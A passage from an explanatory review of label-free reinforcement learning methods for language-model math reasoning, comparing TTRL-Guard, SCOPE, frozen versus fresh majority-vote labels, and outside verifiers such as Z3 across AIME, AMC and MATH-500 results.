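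- **A reward for runners-up.** While the flip rate is high, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small reward.
- **Skipped questions.** If a question's answer was once contested and now has high agreement, training skips it some of the time.

The formula for the first change makes updates smallest when the flip rate is highest, although the abstract says it reduces updates when the rate falls. Training therefore slows while the answer is changing most, when the correct answer can still win. The reward for runners-up gives the correct answer some direct support, but only if it is already common. With 64 solutions, a correct answer qualifies with 20 votes but not with 10. Skipping does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so it also limits training on questions that have settled on the correct answer.

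Lin and colleagues compared TTRL-Guard with plain TTRL and with their own runs of SCOPE. These are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500:

| Model | Plain TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

Most of the 3.2-point margin on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a gain of about two and a half questions. The average margin on the other three benchmarks is 1.4 points. SCOPE scored slightly above plain voting on the Llama model and slightly below it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its advantage doesn't carry over to every model. Lin and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between seeds.

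For the Llama model, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of method. TTRL-Guard raised its MATH-500 score from 52.1% to 57.3%, but Zuo and colleagues had reported 61.6% for the same model with unmodified TTRL. The clearer benefit is at the level of individual questions. In this comparison, the share that got substantially worse during training fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. (The same paper elsewhere puts the share under plain TTRL at 53.8%.)

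### Frozen or fresh labels

Another way to slow entrenchment is to take all the votes before training begins and never update them. The evidence on this conflicts. Shafayat and colleagues found frozen labels stable and about as good as fresh ones, while Wilson and colleagues found that they delivered far less of the gold update. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Shafayat and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
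|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Questions per step | 16 | 256 |
| Rollouts per question | 32 | 16 |
| Algorithm | RLOO, weak drift penalty | GRPO, no drift penalty |
| Part of training studied | Long enough for fresh labels to become unstable | Mainly the first 20 steps |
| Measure | Accuracy on held-out tests | Similarity to the gold update |

The last two rows probably explain most of the conflict. A frozen label can deliver less of the gold update simply because it goes out of date. As the model improves on a question, fewer of its solutions match an old wrong label. Once none match, every advantage in the group is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. According to Wilson and colleagues, a smaller update in the right direction acts much like a lower learning rate. That slows learning in a run of 20 steps but may make little difference over hundreds,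 and it limits how far the model can drift towards a shared answer.

Frozen labels also did well in *Spurious Rewards*, where a majority reward based on votes taken before training performed nearly as well as gold labels after 300 steps. Wilson and colleagues' result still matters if the update also points in a worse direction, because more steps would not fix that.

The slowly changing teacher in *Co-rewarding* is a compromise, as its labels improve with the model but are slow to reflect a sudden shift towards one answer. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it beat fresh votes by about as much as swapping the wordings did. Fresh labels may be best for runs of a few dozen steps, and frozen or slowly changing ones for runs of a few hundred.

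### The model's own beliefs and outside evidence

SCOPE, Co-rewarding, DARE, CoRE and TTRL-Guard all reuse information the model already had: its probabilities, its wording, its answers to a reworded question or its earlier votes. These methods can recover a correct answer only if the model sampled it and one of these signals favours it. If the model is confidently and consistently wrong, all of these signals favour the same wrong answer. Running code or a logic solver such as Z3 can give a result that contradicts the model's answer, which may be why the one dramatic improvement over plain voting came from Z3.

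How much an outside check adds depends on what it examines. Wang and colleagues show how a TTRL-trained model solved a problem about a woman who walks nine kilometres and stops for coffee. The model calculates that the stop lasted −24 minutes, drops the minus sign and reaches the correct total, 204. A vote rewards this solution, and so would a check that used a program copying its steps. A proof checker would reject the invalid step, but it needs the whole argument written in a formal language and a faithful translation of the question.

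Having a model check its own answers can also help when no separate verifier is available, as long as checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* by rewarding a model according to its own verification of its answers. They regard the results as preliminary evidence that such rewards can avoid the limits of rewards based on confidence or agreement. The self-checking runs by Liao and colleagues also suggest that checking helps, since all three models beat plain voting, although Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so by only 0.9 points.

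Most of these methods train without gold labels, but many need them to choose settings. Early stopping explicitly uses a labeled set. Lin and colleagues warn that TTRL-Guard's settings may need tuning for each dataset, and Liao and colleagues compared values of ω by accuracy on the test questions. CoRE used the same settings for every model and benchmark, which is closer to the situation of someone with no answers.
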